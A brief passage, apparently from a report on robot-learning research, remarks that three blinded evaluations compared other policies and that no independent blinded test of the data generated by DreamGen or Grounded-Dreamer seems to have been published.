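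These three blinded evaluations compared other policies and training methods. Nobody seems to have published an independent or blinded test of what DreamGen's or Grounded-Dreamer's generated data add.
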